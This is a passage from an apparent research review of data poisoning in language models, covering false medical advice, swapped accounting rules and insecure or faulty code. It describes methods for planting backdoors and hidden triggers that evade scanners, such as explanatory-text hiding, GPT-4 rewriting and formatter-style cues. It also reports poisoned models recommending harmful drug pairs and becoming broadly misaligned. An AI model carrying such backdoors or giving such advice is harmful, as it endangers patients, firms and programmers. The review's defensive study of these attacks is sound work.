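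Carew, a physician who summarised the paper for other clinicians, calls the use of a single training dataset, The Pile, a significant limitation. The Pile contains a lot of medical literature, and most of its mentions of the 60 concepts come from two collections of research papers and abstracts. A corpus that is mostly web pages might be easier to poison because it would have fewer vetted documents to counter the false articles.

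The articles were also more crudely false than the swapped accounting standard or the faulty line of code. Each one argued for bad medical advice from beginning to end, which the supplement calls "overt misinformation", and a specialist would probably object within a few paragraphs. A true article with one wrong drug dose would be much harder to spot, but it would also contain much less false text, and the study doesn't show whether a model would pick up the error at the same poisoning dose.

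*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a later project, suggests that planting false knowledge can be difficult. Its developers wanted models that knew little about biological weapons, so they filtered such material out of the pretraining corpus and, as an extra safeguard, tried adding synthetic documents with false information on the subject. The false documents made the models slightly slower to learn the real material later, but the developers found no compelling evidence that they helped beyond filtering. Fine-tuning on them often raised the models' scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. The developers suspect that the documents taught the models enough general biology to guess well on the tests, and that the falsehoods never formed a coherent picture because the documents were written piecemeal.

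These findings conflict with Alber's less than they seem to. *Deep Ignorance* used test questions to check whether false documents removed or blocked correct knowledge. Alber's group measured how often a model wrote something dangerous when continuing a sentence, and that model's test scores didn't change either. A model can write bad advice more often and still answer multiple-choice questions correctly.

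No one appears to have repeated Alber's pretraining experiment with a larger model or with one later trained as a chatbot. Studies of larger models have used fine-tuning, which takes much less computing power.

### Fine-tuning on patient notes

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on commercial and open models in prevention, treatment and diagnosis. The researchers used 1,200 discharge notes from a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. They had GPT-4 shorten the notes, then collected a normal and an altered answer to each of three questions about each note. The altered answers were that the patient should not have the Covid-19 vaccine, should take ibuprofen with warfarin, or needed a long list of scans. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner, raises the risk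 of serious bleeding.

The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on normal answers and another on altered ones, using 1,000 of the notes, and tested both copies on the other 200. The copy trained on normal answers serves as a matched control. Each cell in the table gives its rate first and the poisoned copy's rate second:

| Model | Recommends the vaccine | Prescribes the harmful drug pair | Orders an MRI scan |
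|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 45.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 21.9% → 85.1% |
| Llama-3.3, 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 46.8% → 98.0% |
| Llama-2, 70B | 86.6% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 80.6% | 18.9% → 83.6% |
| Llama-2, 7B | 95.0% → 1.5% | 1.5% → 91.0% | 23.9% → 90.6% |

Before any fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 recommended the vaccine for only 8.0% of patients, often because it considered the others too ill. Fine-tuning on normal answers raised the rate to 86.6%, while the poisoned copy recommended the vaccine for 2.5%. The model fine-tuned on normal answers is the important control because it is the one the hospital would have had if nobody had tampered with the data. Comparing the poisoned copy only with the original would miss most of the attack's effect.

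The models also gave reasons for their bad advice. Yang and colleagues found that they recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease, which the drug can make worse, and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers, which the scanner's magnet can disturb. Models trained on the Boston notes behaved similarly on 200 patient summaries from published case reports, so they had learned more than the style of one hospital's records.

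The training answers in this experiment repeated one simple falsehood for every patient. A pharmacist who read many of them would soon ask why more than half of the patients were on warfarin and ibuprofen. An attacker could make the error harder to notice by limiting the bad advice to one rare condition, but Yang's experiment doesn't test that.

The effect grew steadily with the share of altered answers in the fine-tuning set. For CT scans and X-rays, it levelled off when about 75% of the answers were altered, or about 750 of the 1,000 examples. Yang and colleagues conclude that complex medical tasks need a higher concentration of poison than the simpler attacks in earlier research, such as making a model always recommend one restaurant. To get the rates in the table, an attacker would need to control most of the fine-tuning examples, which few outsiders do. The researchers had in mind someone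 who fine-tunes a model and then offers it for download, and who therefore controls all the examples.

They report that poisoned models kept their general medical ability, and GPT-4o's scores mostly match the control's. After the attack on drug advice, it scored 80.2% on MedQA, compared with 80.8% for the control, and after the attack on scans it scored slightly higher than the control. The vaccine attack, however, lowered its MedMCQA score from 73.6% to 69.9%, a gap more than three times its standard error and therefore unlikely to be chance. A buyer without the control model would still have no reason to find 69.9% suspicious.

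An earlier and smaller study, *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (Das, Tariq and colleagues, 2024), tested BioGPT, a model for biomedical text. The researchers fine-tuned it on 65,000 notes about breast cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic, and then on made-up answers that named the wrong drug. Some of these answers were meant to make the model suggest mesna for pain instead of Tylenol. Mesna protects the bladder during some kinds of chemotherapy and does nothing for pain. The poisoned models named the planted drugs much more often than clean ones did, but differed little from them on the usual automatic measures of fluency. The researchers call the planted drug name a "trigger", but the user doesn't have to type it, because it appears in the model's answer to an ordinary question.

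An attacker with direct access to a model can plant false medical claims without altering its training text. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) did this by directly changing about 1.1% of a model's parameters, and tested the method on 1,025 false biomedical claims.

### Larger and newer models

Yang and colleagues conclude that newer models are no safer. Their Llama results support this, since the poisoned Llama-3.3 prescribed the harmful drug pair more often than the poisoned Llama-2 of the same size. The researchers suggest that stricter filtering of Llama-3.3's pretraining data may have left it less accustomed to bad text. The evidence for OpenAI's models points slightly the other way. GPT-4o's rates changed less than GPT-4's on all six measures (the vaccine, the drug pair and four kinds of scan), though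 on the scans GPT-4o started from higher rates and had less room to rise. Both models are now old, and no comparable test of the models released in 2026 appears to have been published.

In other work on GPT-4o, *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) found that performance and safety both fell sharply when 10% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect, and that the model became extremely unreliable once more than half was. It concluded that organisations with sensitive uses should avoid fine-tuning unless they need it. The 10% figure is not directly comparable with the 75% in Yang's experiment, because 10% is where the damage became obvious and 75% is where adding more poison stopped making a difference.

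Wrong medical advice can also change how a model behaves outside medicine. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and produced a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones had more technical detail. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on either kind of wrong answer, and the subtle errors had a slightly larger effect. Removing only the absurd answers from a health dataset would therefore leave in the kind that did slightly more harm in this experiment.

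### Chatbots and an invented eye disease

All of these results come from laboratories. The closest thing to a public test began in March 2024, when Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania that supposedly caused sore eyes and pinkish eyelids. Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI* describes how Thunström posted about it online and then uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server. Thunström left plenty of clues for human readers, including the suffix "mania", which belongs to psychiatry, and a note in one of the papers thanking a professor at the Starfleet Academy.

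By April, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and the search assistant Perplexity gave its prevalence as one person in 90,000. According to Smithsonian Magazine, some of these answers were to questions about discoloured eyelids that did not mention the disease. At least one peer-reviewed paper cited a fake study and described the condition as real. The journal retracted the paper after *Nature* asked about it.

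The chatbots probably found the disease through live web search, since developers rarely pretrain and release a new model within a few weeks, so the case is weak evidence about training data. It does show how easily a false claim spreads when no true statement contradicts it. About a month after *Nature* wrote about the hoax, the Hindustan Times columnist asked ChatGPT about bixonimania. ChatGPT replied that it did not recognise the term, which might be a typo or a joke. The answer was safe, but it suggests that the model had not learned that the disease was a hoax.

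*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a review of 41 security studies, goes much further than this evidence allows. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues conclude in it that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care AI system, whatever the size of its dataset. For language models, the fixed number comes from backdoor experiments such as those of Souly and colleagues, in which 100 documents were too few to install a backdoor during pretraining. Abtahi and colleagues illustrate the danger with eight scenarios, including a scan-reading program that misses pneumonia in certain groups of patients. They state that these are projections and not documented incidents, and they rate their confidence in each as medium or low.

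Nobody has shown that poisoned training data injured a patient. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the published research, found no direct evidence on whether wrong medical advice from AI in general leads to treatment delays, misuse of medicines, hospital admissions or deaths. Most studies measure whether an answer is accurate or safe, not what happens when someone acts on it. Any such injuries would be hard to find, because medical records seldom show whether the patient or the doctor asked a chatbot first.

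## Altered financial standards and advice

Most false medical claims are false everywhere, but an accounting rule can be right for an American company and wrong for a French one. An error in an accounting guide can therefore be a real rule attributed to the wrong set of standards.

### Two rulebooks with one vocabulary

Listed companies in the European Union and many other countries prepare their accounts under International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). American companies use US generally accepted accounting principles (US GAAP). The two rulebooks share most of their vocabulary and agree on a great deal, but they give opposite answers to some narrow questions:

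| Question | IFRS | US GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| May a firm cost its inventory by last-in-first-out? | No | Yes |
| If written-down inventory regains its value, does the firm reverse the write-down? | Yes, up to the original cost | Generally no |
| May a firm revalue its buildings upwards? | Yes | Generally no |
| Does a firm record the cost of developing a product as an asset? | Yes, once the project meets set conditions | Generally no, apart from some software |

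Swapping "IFRS" and "US GAAP" in a sentence about any of these rows makes it false without making it sound odd.

The inventory rule shows how such a swap can change a firm's reported profit. Suppose a firm buys 100 units at $10 each, then another 100 at $12, and sells 100 at $15. To calculate its profit, it has to decide which units it sold. Under first-in-first-out (FIFO) it assumes it sold the oldest, so its cost of sales is 100 × $10 = $1,000. Under last-in-first-out (LIFO) it assumes it sold the newest, so the cost is 100 × $12 = $1,200. The gross profit is therefore $500 under FIFO and $300 under LIFO. Some American firms choose LIFO because it lowers their taxable profit when prices are rising.

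IAS 2, the IFRS standard on inventories, allows only FIFO or a weighted average for interchangeable goods. The average here is $11 a unit, which gives a cost of $1,100. Topic 330 of the US accounting codification allows FIFO, average cost and LIFO.

Suppose a model has learned that IFRS permits LIFO, and a French company asks it which permitted method gives the lowest profit. The model recommends LIFO and calculates a cost of sales of $1,200. The arithmetic is correct, so recalculating it won't reveal the error. But the company can't use the answer, because IFRS prohibits LIFO. The figure overstates the cost by $200 compared with FIFO and by $100 compared with the weighted average.

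International standards allowed LIFO as an alternative until a revision took effect in 2005, so a 1990s textbook can introduce this error into a corpus. American web pages also often explain LIFO without naming the rulebook, since their readers need only one. Even a knowledge graph could mislead a checker if it listed LIFO as a permitted method without recording the rulebook and the date.

It would be hard to corrupt what a model learns about the ban on LIFO, though, because introductory comparisons of the two rulebooks nearly always mention it. A technical point that only a few specialist pages discuss would be much easier to corrupt.

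### The missing pretraining experiment

No published study appears to have planted altered accounting or regulatory rules in a pretraining corpus. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on financial AI, and the data-poisoning studies it describes alter labels, numbers and records, not the wording of a rule.

The closest experiments continued training finished models on synthetic documents. *Believe It or Not* used such documents to implant a false claim about trading based on the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Some traders do look for price levels derived from this sequence, but the documents presented the pattern as a proven effect of human psychology that high-frequency trading firms had built into their algorithms. The models trained only on English documents, but their answers in other languages also matched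 the implanted claims. A false accounting rule planted in English might therefore reach someone who asks about it in Spanish.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers normally used 40,000 synthetic documents for each set of falsehoods, at about 500 tokens per document, or 20 million tokens per set. One set contained false claims about the US drug regulator's approval of Relyvrio, a medicine for the nerve disease ALS. A model can simply repeat a false claim about a regulator's decision, while a false accounting rule does harm when a model applies it to a company's figures.

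### Wrong answers in a fine-tuning set

There is more evidence about wrong financial advice in fine-tuning data. The most detailed comes from Ouyang and colleagues' *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, which covers finance, health, law and code. Three experts sorted example answers into correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples each, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers correct and the rest either all obviously wrong or all subtly wrong. They had no subtly wrong set for code, so they didn't test the effect of plausible bugs.

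A language model graded each copy's answers to 100 new questions on a five-step scale from excellent to dangerous. The table shows the percentage of graded answers that were poor or dangerous. For subtle errors in finance and health, the published counts add up to only about 50 answers per copy.

| Subject and type of error | No fine-tuning | 10% wrong | 25% wrong | 50% wrong | 75% wrong | 90% wrong |
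|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, obvious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 85 |
| Finance, subtle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 67 |
| Health, obvious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 56 | 77 |
| Health, subtle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 84 |
| Law, obvious | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 41 | 90 |
| Law, subtle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 85 |
| Code, obvious | 4 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 29 | 49 |

GPT-4o gave bad financial answers only when at least half of the training answers were obviously wrong, or three quarters were subtly wrong. It had already learned a good deal about personal finance, so it took a large share of wrong answers to make its advice worse. Errors also had to heavily outnumber correct examples in Churina's continued-pretraining experiments.

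The low figures for subtle errors may be partly due to the grading. Language models often miss plausible mistakes, and if the grader accepts a subtly wrong answer as good, the harm from the training isn't counted. Some of the errors the study classed as subtle were also fairly obvious. One copy, trained on 90% subtly wrong answers, falsely claimed that municipal bonds are "essentially risk-free" because the US government backs them. State and local governments issue these bonds, and some have defaulted. The same answer contained at least three more false claims, including that the interest is always free of state tax.

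An answer about patents was closer to the LIFO inventory example. It stated that when two inventors file at almost the same time, US law still favours whoever had the idea first. That was the rule until 2013, when the United States switched to favouring the first to file, so a lawyer who remembers the old rule might not notice the mistake.

The paper contradicts itself about small doses. According to its abstract, doses of 10–25% incorrect data "dramatically degrade domain performance", and its conclusion includes a similar warning about 10%. In the results section, however, the effect of the same doses is described as insignificant. The table supports the results section, because no finance or health model gave a poor or dangerous answer at those doses. The study's own numbers therefore provide little support for the 10% threshold, which also came up in connection with medical models.

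The best grade became much rarer after fine-tuning. The original GPT-4o got "excellent" for 89 of 97 finance answers, compared with 16 of 99 after fine-tuning with 10% obvious errors, 14 of 100 with 25%, and 17 of 99 with 50%. Because the drop was about the same when the errors increased fivefold, it probably has another cause, such as the fine-tuned models copying the shorter style of the training answers. Ouyang and colleagues can't separate the effect of the errors from the effect of fine-tuning itself because they have no matched control. The point marked "100% correct" on their graphs is the original GPT-4o without fine-tuning, not a copy trained on 6,000 correct answers.

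Two of the paper's three authors work at Invisible Technologies, which sells training data and related services to AI developers. The company stands to gain if developers believe that even a little bad data is ruinous, which is a reason to trust the paper's tables over its abstract. However, the paper's other main recommendation, to avoid unnecessary fine-tuning, is unlikely to help the company's sales.

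### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

Ouyang and colleagues also asked the fine-tuned models questions unrelated to their training. Asked how to put out a pan of burning oil, a model trained mostly on bad financial answers recommended pouring water on it, which spreads the fire. With 90% obviously wrong financial answers, 22.5% of the replies to unrelated questions were harmful, and with 90% subtly wrong ones the figure was 38.9%. The corresponding figures for law were 29.7% and 46.5%. Both subjects had no harmful replies once at least half of the training data was correct. (The table for health repeats the finance figures exactly, so the real ones are missing.)

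This is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues first described in 2025 after fine-tuning models on insecure code. Their dataset paired 6,000 requests for Python programs with answers that contained security holes and did not warn the user. According to Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models also became toxic in conversations unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter coding model. It did not occur after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

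The controls suggest that fine-tuning can shift the model towards acting like a careless or hostile assistant in general, because this one change makes the insecure answers to all 6,000 different coding tasks more probable. The shift then affects other subjects. If the user wants insecure code for a lesson, a helpful assistant would write it too, so the training does not favour the same shift.

Training on bad advice causes misalignment at least as readily as training on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, wrong answers caused more misalignment than insecure code, and the amount was similar in every subject, including personal finance. The researchers attribute the gap to how they generated the advice, not to anything special about code. In Ouyang's experiments, by contrast, no copy of the model trained on bad code gave a harmful reply to an unrelated question.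 But at least 10% of the examples in those copies' training data were correct, so the two results may not conflict.

Several later studies used a dataset of risky financial advice. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes 6,000 examples in which the assistant gives advice such as putting emergency savings into volatile investments or borrowing money to speculate. To look for wider effects, the researchers ask 56 open-ended questions and have GPT-4o score the answers for alignment, counting those below 30 out of 100 as misaligned.

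*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on risky financial data gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time, while the aligned version it was compared with gave none. The fine-tuned model's score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. A test of its financial knowledge would not reveal these changes.

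Ordinary text in the same training set seems to suppress the effect. For *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model and a 9-billion-parameter model separately on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice and bad medical advice, producing six models. Half of each training set was normal chat. Only the 8-billion-parameter model trained on financial advice became clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18%, plus or minus 8 points. The other five showed almost no misalignment.

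*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes 6,000 pairs of risky and safe financial advice. The safe advice, which GPT-4o wrote to go with the risky set, is suitable for a matched control.

A developer who asks a model general questions might notice emergent misalignment caused by a badly corrupted advice dataset, but probably wouldn't discover a false inventory rule. Wrongly allowing LIFO is a factual mistake rather than reckless advice, so learning it is unlikely to make the model a worse assistant in general. Nobody appears to have tested this with accounting rules, but Tian and Rizoiu's false statements about capital cities did no measurable general damage beyond that of the matched true ones.

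### Fraud detectors and price forecasts

Studies of poisoning in finance more often concern prediction models than language models. Prediction models learn from tables of transactions or prices, and an attacker corrupts them by changing records or labels rather than sentences. Their error rates are therefore not direct evidence of how a chatbot would learn a false rule.

Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, trained a random forest to find fraud in a million insurance claims. After they flipped 5% of the labels, the share of frauds that the model caught fell from 88% to 47%. Zeng and colleagues repeat this result in their survey, but the paper's figures can't all be right. The poisoned model wrongly flagged 2.8% of honest claims, so it cleared the other 97.2%. Its overall accuracy has to be an average of 47% and 97.2%, weighted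 by how common fraud is. The reported accuracy of 74.5% would require about 45% of the claims to be fraudulent:

0.45 × 47% + 0.55 × 97.2% ≈ 75%.

With that much fraud, about 93% of the claims that the model flagged would be genuine frauds. The paper reports 38%.

The paper also describes the dose both as 5% of all labels and as 5% of the fraud labels. The clean model's results imply that only about 2% of claims were fraudulent, or 20,000 in a million. In a million claims, flipping 5% of all labels would mark 49,000 honest claims as fraud, more than twice the 19,000 real frauds that kept their label. Flipping 5% of the fraud labels alone would change only 1,000 records.

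For *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* (2022), Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues trained a small neural network on Google's daily share price from 2006 to 2014. The network used 30 days of price changes to recommend buying or selling, based on where the price was expected to be two weeks later. They then swapped "buy" and "sell" on 10% of the training examples, choosing those on which the clean model had done worst financially. In simulated trading on later prices, this turned a profit of $2,748 into a loss of $915.

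The poisoned model's accuracy fell only slightly, because accuracy counts all mistakes equally, however much money they lose. A bank that monitored only accuracy would have had little warning. The size of the loss is less certain, because the test covered one share and the two networks started from different random values. An attacker would need access to the firm's training data and model.

Small changes to a model's input numbers can also distort its forecast without changing the model. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Alfeld and colleagues on models that predict each price from the previous few and then use that prediction to make the next one. Small changes to the starting prices therefore carried forward. With real natural-gas prices, changes limited to 10% in total produced sharp spikes or dips in the forecast at chosen dates. Alfeld's group called this data poisoning,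 but the model was fixed, so it is closer to false search results that mislead a chatbot than to a false statement in its training text.

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest parallel to quiet poisoning, an attack on bank fraud detectors. Banks regularly retrain these detectors on recent transactions. A criminal who controls a customer's account can make transfers that resemble the customer's usual spending. If the detector takes them for legitimate, the bank's own system labels them as normal and adds them to the next training set, so the attacker doesn't need to alter any labels. The retrained detector may then accept larger thefts.

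The researchers simulated this by adding artificial frauds against 30 customers to more than a million real transfers from an Italian bank. An attacker who knew everything about the detector went unnoticed and stole up to €1 million. The detector caught attackers with partial or no knowledge 55–91% of the time, but often only after weeks, and they still stole between €41,995 and €388,342 on average. The researchers consider the full-knowledge case hardly realistic, given banks' security.

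Filters that look for outliers don't help, since the fraudulent transfers look like the customer's own. Paladini and colleagues instead altered some legitimate transactions to resemble such frauds, labelled them correctly as fraud, and added them to the training data before any attack. Against attackers with limited knowledge, this defence sometimes stopped the theft completely and otherwise cut the average amount stolen by 32–96%. It also raised false alarms by 13–83%, depending on the type of detector. One type, which asks human analysts to label selected transactions, improved less and in some cases got worse.

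## Faulty logic in code

A model can learn a wrong accounting rule from the source code of a bookkeeping program as well as from prose. Some faulty code in a training corpus does the wrong thing because the programmer chose a wrong boundary, swapped two conditions or used the wrong rounding rule. Other faulty code does its job correctly but is insecure, so an attacker could exploit it to steal data or take over a computer. Quiet poisoning can involve either kind, but nearly all experiments on poisoned code have used insecure code.

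### One box too many

Suppose a wine merchant packs bottles in boxes of 12 and needs a program that calculates how many boxes an order will take. A model might suggest this Python function:

```python
def boxes_needed(bottles):
    return bottles // 12 + 1
```

The `//` operator divides and drops the remainder, so 30 // 12 is 2. Adding 1 accounts for the last, partly filled box. The results are right until an order fills its boxes exactly:

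| Bottles ordered | Faulty function | Correct number of boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 24 | 3 | 2 |

A programmer who tries the first three orders will probably accept the function. It fails only on multiples of 12, which would be one order in twelve if customers bought random numbers of bottles. But many people buy wine by the case, so the error could affect a large share of real orders. The line `(bottles + 11) // 12` always gives the correct number.

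The faulty line would be correct if the merchant numbered the bottles from 0, since bottle 24 would then be in box 24 // 12 + 1, which is box 3. Only someone who knows what the function is for can tell that the line is wrong. Lines like it probably occur in many working programs, so a filter that deleted them would delete good code.

Insecure code, unlike faulty logic, is easier to find with a scanner than with tests. A program that uses a 1,024-bit encryption key, where good practice calls for 2,048 bits, still encrypts and decrypts every message correctly, so it passes any test of its output. But a scanner with a rule about key length can flag the short key in any program. Researchers can therefore count insecure suggestions with a scanner or against a published list of flaws, whereas counting logic errors takes a separate set of tests for each program. This is probably one reason why research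 on poisoned code has concentrated on security.

### Poisoned code completion

Code-completion tools suggest the next lines as a programmer types. In 2021 Schuster and colleagues showed that poisoned training files could change these suggestions. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes how that attack made two completion systems recommend ECB, a naive way of encrypting data that can leave patterns visible. The poisoned files contained the insecure code openly, so a scanner could find and remove them before training.

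Aghakhani's group tried two ways of getting past such scanners. One, called Covert, put the insecure examples in explanatory text that scanners usually ignore. The other, TrojanPuzzle, also left out the most suspicious part of each example, and the model later filled it in from the user's own file. The researchers fine-tuned CodeGen, an open model with 350 million parameters, on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. For each of four security flaws, they gave the model 40 unfinished files it had not trained on and asked for ten suggestions per file. They counted the attack as successful on a file if at least one suggestion contained the planted flaw.

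The open attack succeeded on 41.9% of files on average, Covert on 41.3% and TrojanPuzzle on 20.4%. Before fine-tuning, the model produced two of the four flaws in 12.5% and 2.5% of files and never produced the other two, so most of the effect came from the poison. Doubling the number of clean files halved the poisoned share to 0.1%, but the success rates fell only to 36.3%, 34.8% and 20.0%. This fits the finding that the number of backdoor documents matters more than their share. Longer training on the same mixture weakened the attacks. For one flaw, the open attack's rate fell from 72.5% after the second pass through the data to 45% after the tenth.

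The attacks did worst on the flaw whose insecure code was rarest. That code occurred seven times in 18,310 public repositories, compared with 504 and 87 times for the two flaws on which the attacks did best. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest that the poison had more to change when the model had hardly learned the code beforehand. A topic may therefore be harder to corrupt when the wrong answer is rare, even though it is easier to corrupt when correct statements are rare. Four flaws are too few to settle this.

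Even if the poison escaped a scanner, these attacks could be caught after training, because the model's suggestions contained recognisable insecure code that a scanner in the programmer's editor could flag. In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024), Yan, Wang and colleagues avoided this by having GPT-4 rewrite the insecure code until scanners no longer recognised it, while keeping the flaw. Their attack, CodeBreaker, used the same small model and the same dose of 160 files in 80,000.

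When the unfinished files contained a planted comment as a cue, 18 to 25 of the 40 led to at least one insecure suggestion out of ten, depending on the version of the attack and the length of training. Without the comment, at most one file did. A cue made of ordinary code was less precise. After one pass through the training data, as many as 16 of the 40 files without that cue also led to insecure suggestions. In another version, the only cue was the programming task itself, and about 39% of files led to the flaw at least once in 50 suggestions. That version comes close to quiet poisoning, because anyone who writes that kind of program may get the flaw.

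The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems. This is unsurprising, since HumanEval tests whether code gives the right output, and the planted code produced it.

Yan and colleagues also watched ten programmers use the poisoned model for a small web project in which two of its suggestions were insecure. Nine accepted at least one of the two without changing it, and the tenth edited the code but left the flaw in. Six of the ten had a background in security. The group was too small and the task too artificial to show how often working programmers would do the same. One participant said their main concern was whether the code worked. A programmer with that priority would notice a logic error that shows up on the first run, but could easily miss the extra box.

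### Vulnerable code under an unchanged description

All of these attacks can work with or without a planted cue, as Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*. The clearest experiment without a cue is in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues, 2023), which used models that turn English descriptions into Python code. The researchers took training pairs of a description and safe code, and replaced the code with a vulnerable version that does the same job. They did not change the description, so a user who later asks for that job in ordinary words may get the vulnerable version.

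Their dataset has 823 descriptions. For 255 of these they had both a safe and a vulnerable piece of code, which they sorted into three groups: unchecked user input, insecure settings and weak protection of data. In the main experiment they poisoned 20 training examples from one group, or 2.9% of the training data. They then gave each model 33 or 34 new descriptions from that group and inspected the code by hand. Without poison, none of the models produced vulnerable code. With it, the shares of vulnerable code were:

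| Model | Unchecked input | Insecure settings | Weak data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 41.2% | 36.4% | 33.3% |
| CodeBERT | 11.8% | 27.3% | 33.3% |
| Seq2Seq, trained from scratch | 8.8% | 9.1% | 6.1% |

The percentages come from small counts, since 41.2% is 14 answers out of 34 and 11.8% is 4 out of 34. The researchers also varied the number of poisoned examples from 5 to 40. In the two pre-trained models, CodeT5+ and CodeBERT, the success rate rose by an average of about 5 points for every 5 examples added. The highest rate was about 81%, with less than 6% of the training data poisoned.

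The poison made up a much larger share of the relevant examples. Two of the groups contained only 73 vulnerable examples each. If 33 of these supplied the test descriptions, as seems likely from the numbers, 40 were left for training. Twenty poisoned examples would then be half of the training examples in that group, and 40 would be all of them, though some of the other safe examples may cover similar tasks. If so, poisoning half of the relevant examples made about a third of the pre-trained models' answers vulnerable, somewhat less than the half that simple counting would predict. Cotroneo and colleagues observe that the success rate reached more than thirteen times the percentage of poison, but that percentage is a share of all training data, while the success rate is a share of answers on one kind of task.

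To check whether the attack was noticeable, the researchers measured how similar the generated code was to a reference answer, character by character. For the pre-trained models, the average score changed by about 0.6%, which was not statistically significant. This measure would be a poor guard against logic errors, because a program that tests for "more than 50" instead of "50 or more" may differ from the correct one by a single character. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) repeated the attack on a larger dataset and found that existing detectors struggled to identify the poisoned examples.

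The models were tiny by current standards (CodeT5+ has 220 million parameters), and the fine-tuning set was small enough for one person to read. The experiment's design is still the closest to a test of plain logic errors, because the same method would work with code that gives wrong results.

### A coding style as the cue

Programmers often run their code through a formatter, a tool that standardises spacing and line breaks without changing what the program does. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) used the layout produced by one such tool, Yapf, as the cue for a backdoor. A programmer who uses Yapf supplies the cue in every file without typing anything unusual. The researchers examined the 100 most popular Python projects on GitHub, after setting aside those without code or outside contributions, and found that 68% enforce a formatting style.

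The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, separately for each of five types of flaw. They then asked it to complete real programs and checked the results with a security scanner. The table gives the percentage of completions with the flaw:

| Type of flaw | Poisoned model, with cue | Poisoned model, without cue | Original model, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|
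| Unchecked input | 90.9 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Access to forbidden files | 64.8 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Injected system commands | 80.9 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Injected web scripts | 95.2 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
| Injected database commands | 35.3 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

The original model's rate for unchecked input was also 3.4% when the code had the Yapf layout, so the layout alone did not cause the flaw. Instructing the poisoned model to write code without the flaw made almost no difference. On a separate set of machine-written test programs, its rate with the cue was 94.9% with or without the instruction.

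The rates are high because a large share of the training data was poisoned. Like Yang and colleagues in their work on patient notes, the researchers assumed an attacker who publishes an already tuned model and controls all its training examples. For unchecked input, they used 19,846 examples, half of them poisoned. This is closer to distributing a tampered product than to slipping a few bad files into somebody else's corpus, so the 90.9% rate is weak evidence of what a stray bug on GitHub could do.

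The damage to general ability was also larger than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, the model poisoned with unchecked input lost less than 5% on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming problems. In the results, its score fell from 85.4 to 80.0 on HumanEval and from 90.5 to 83.6 on MBPP. Tran and colleagues did not report a control model fine-tuned the same way on secure code alone, so the extra training may account for part of the loss.

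The experiment shows how a backdoor can amount to a quiet error for some users. A company that formats all its code with Yapf would get the flaw in most relevant suggestions, while a tester whose files are formatted differently would see the model behave almost normally.

### Behaviour that outlasts post-training

The attacks described so far corrupted fine-tuning data, the last data the model trained on. Errors in public code usually enter earlier, during pretraining, and developers then put the model through several more stages, together called post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a planted behaviour survives post-training. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent,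 a system that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer.

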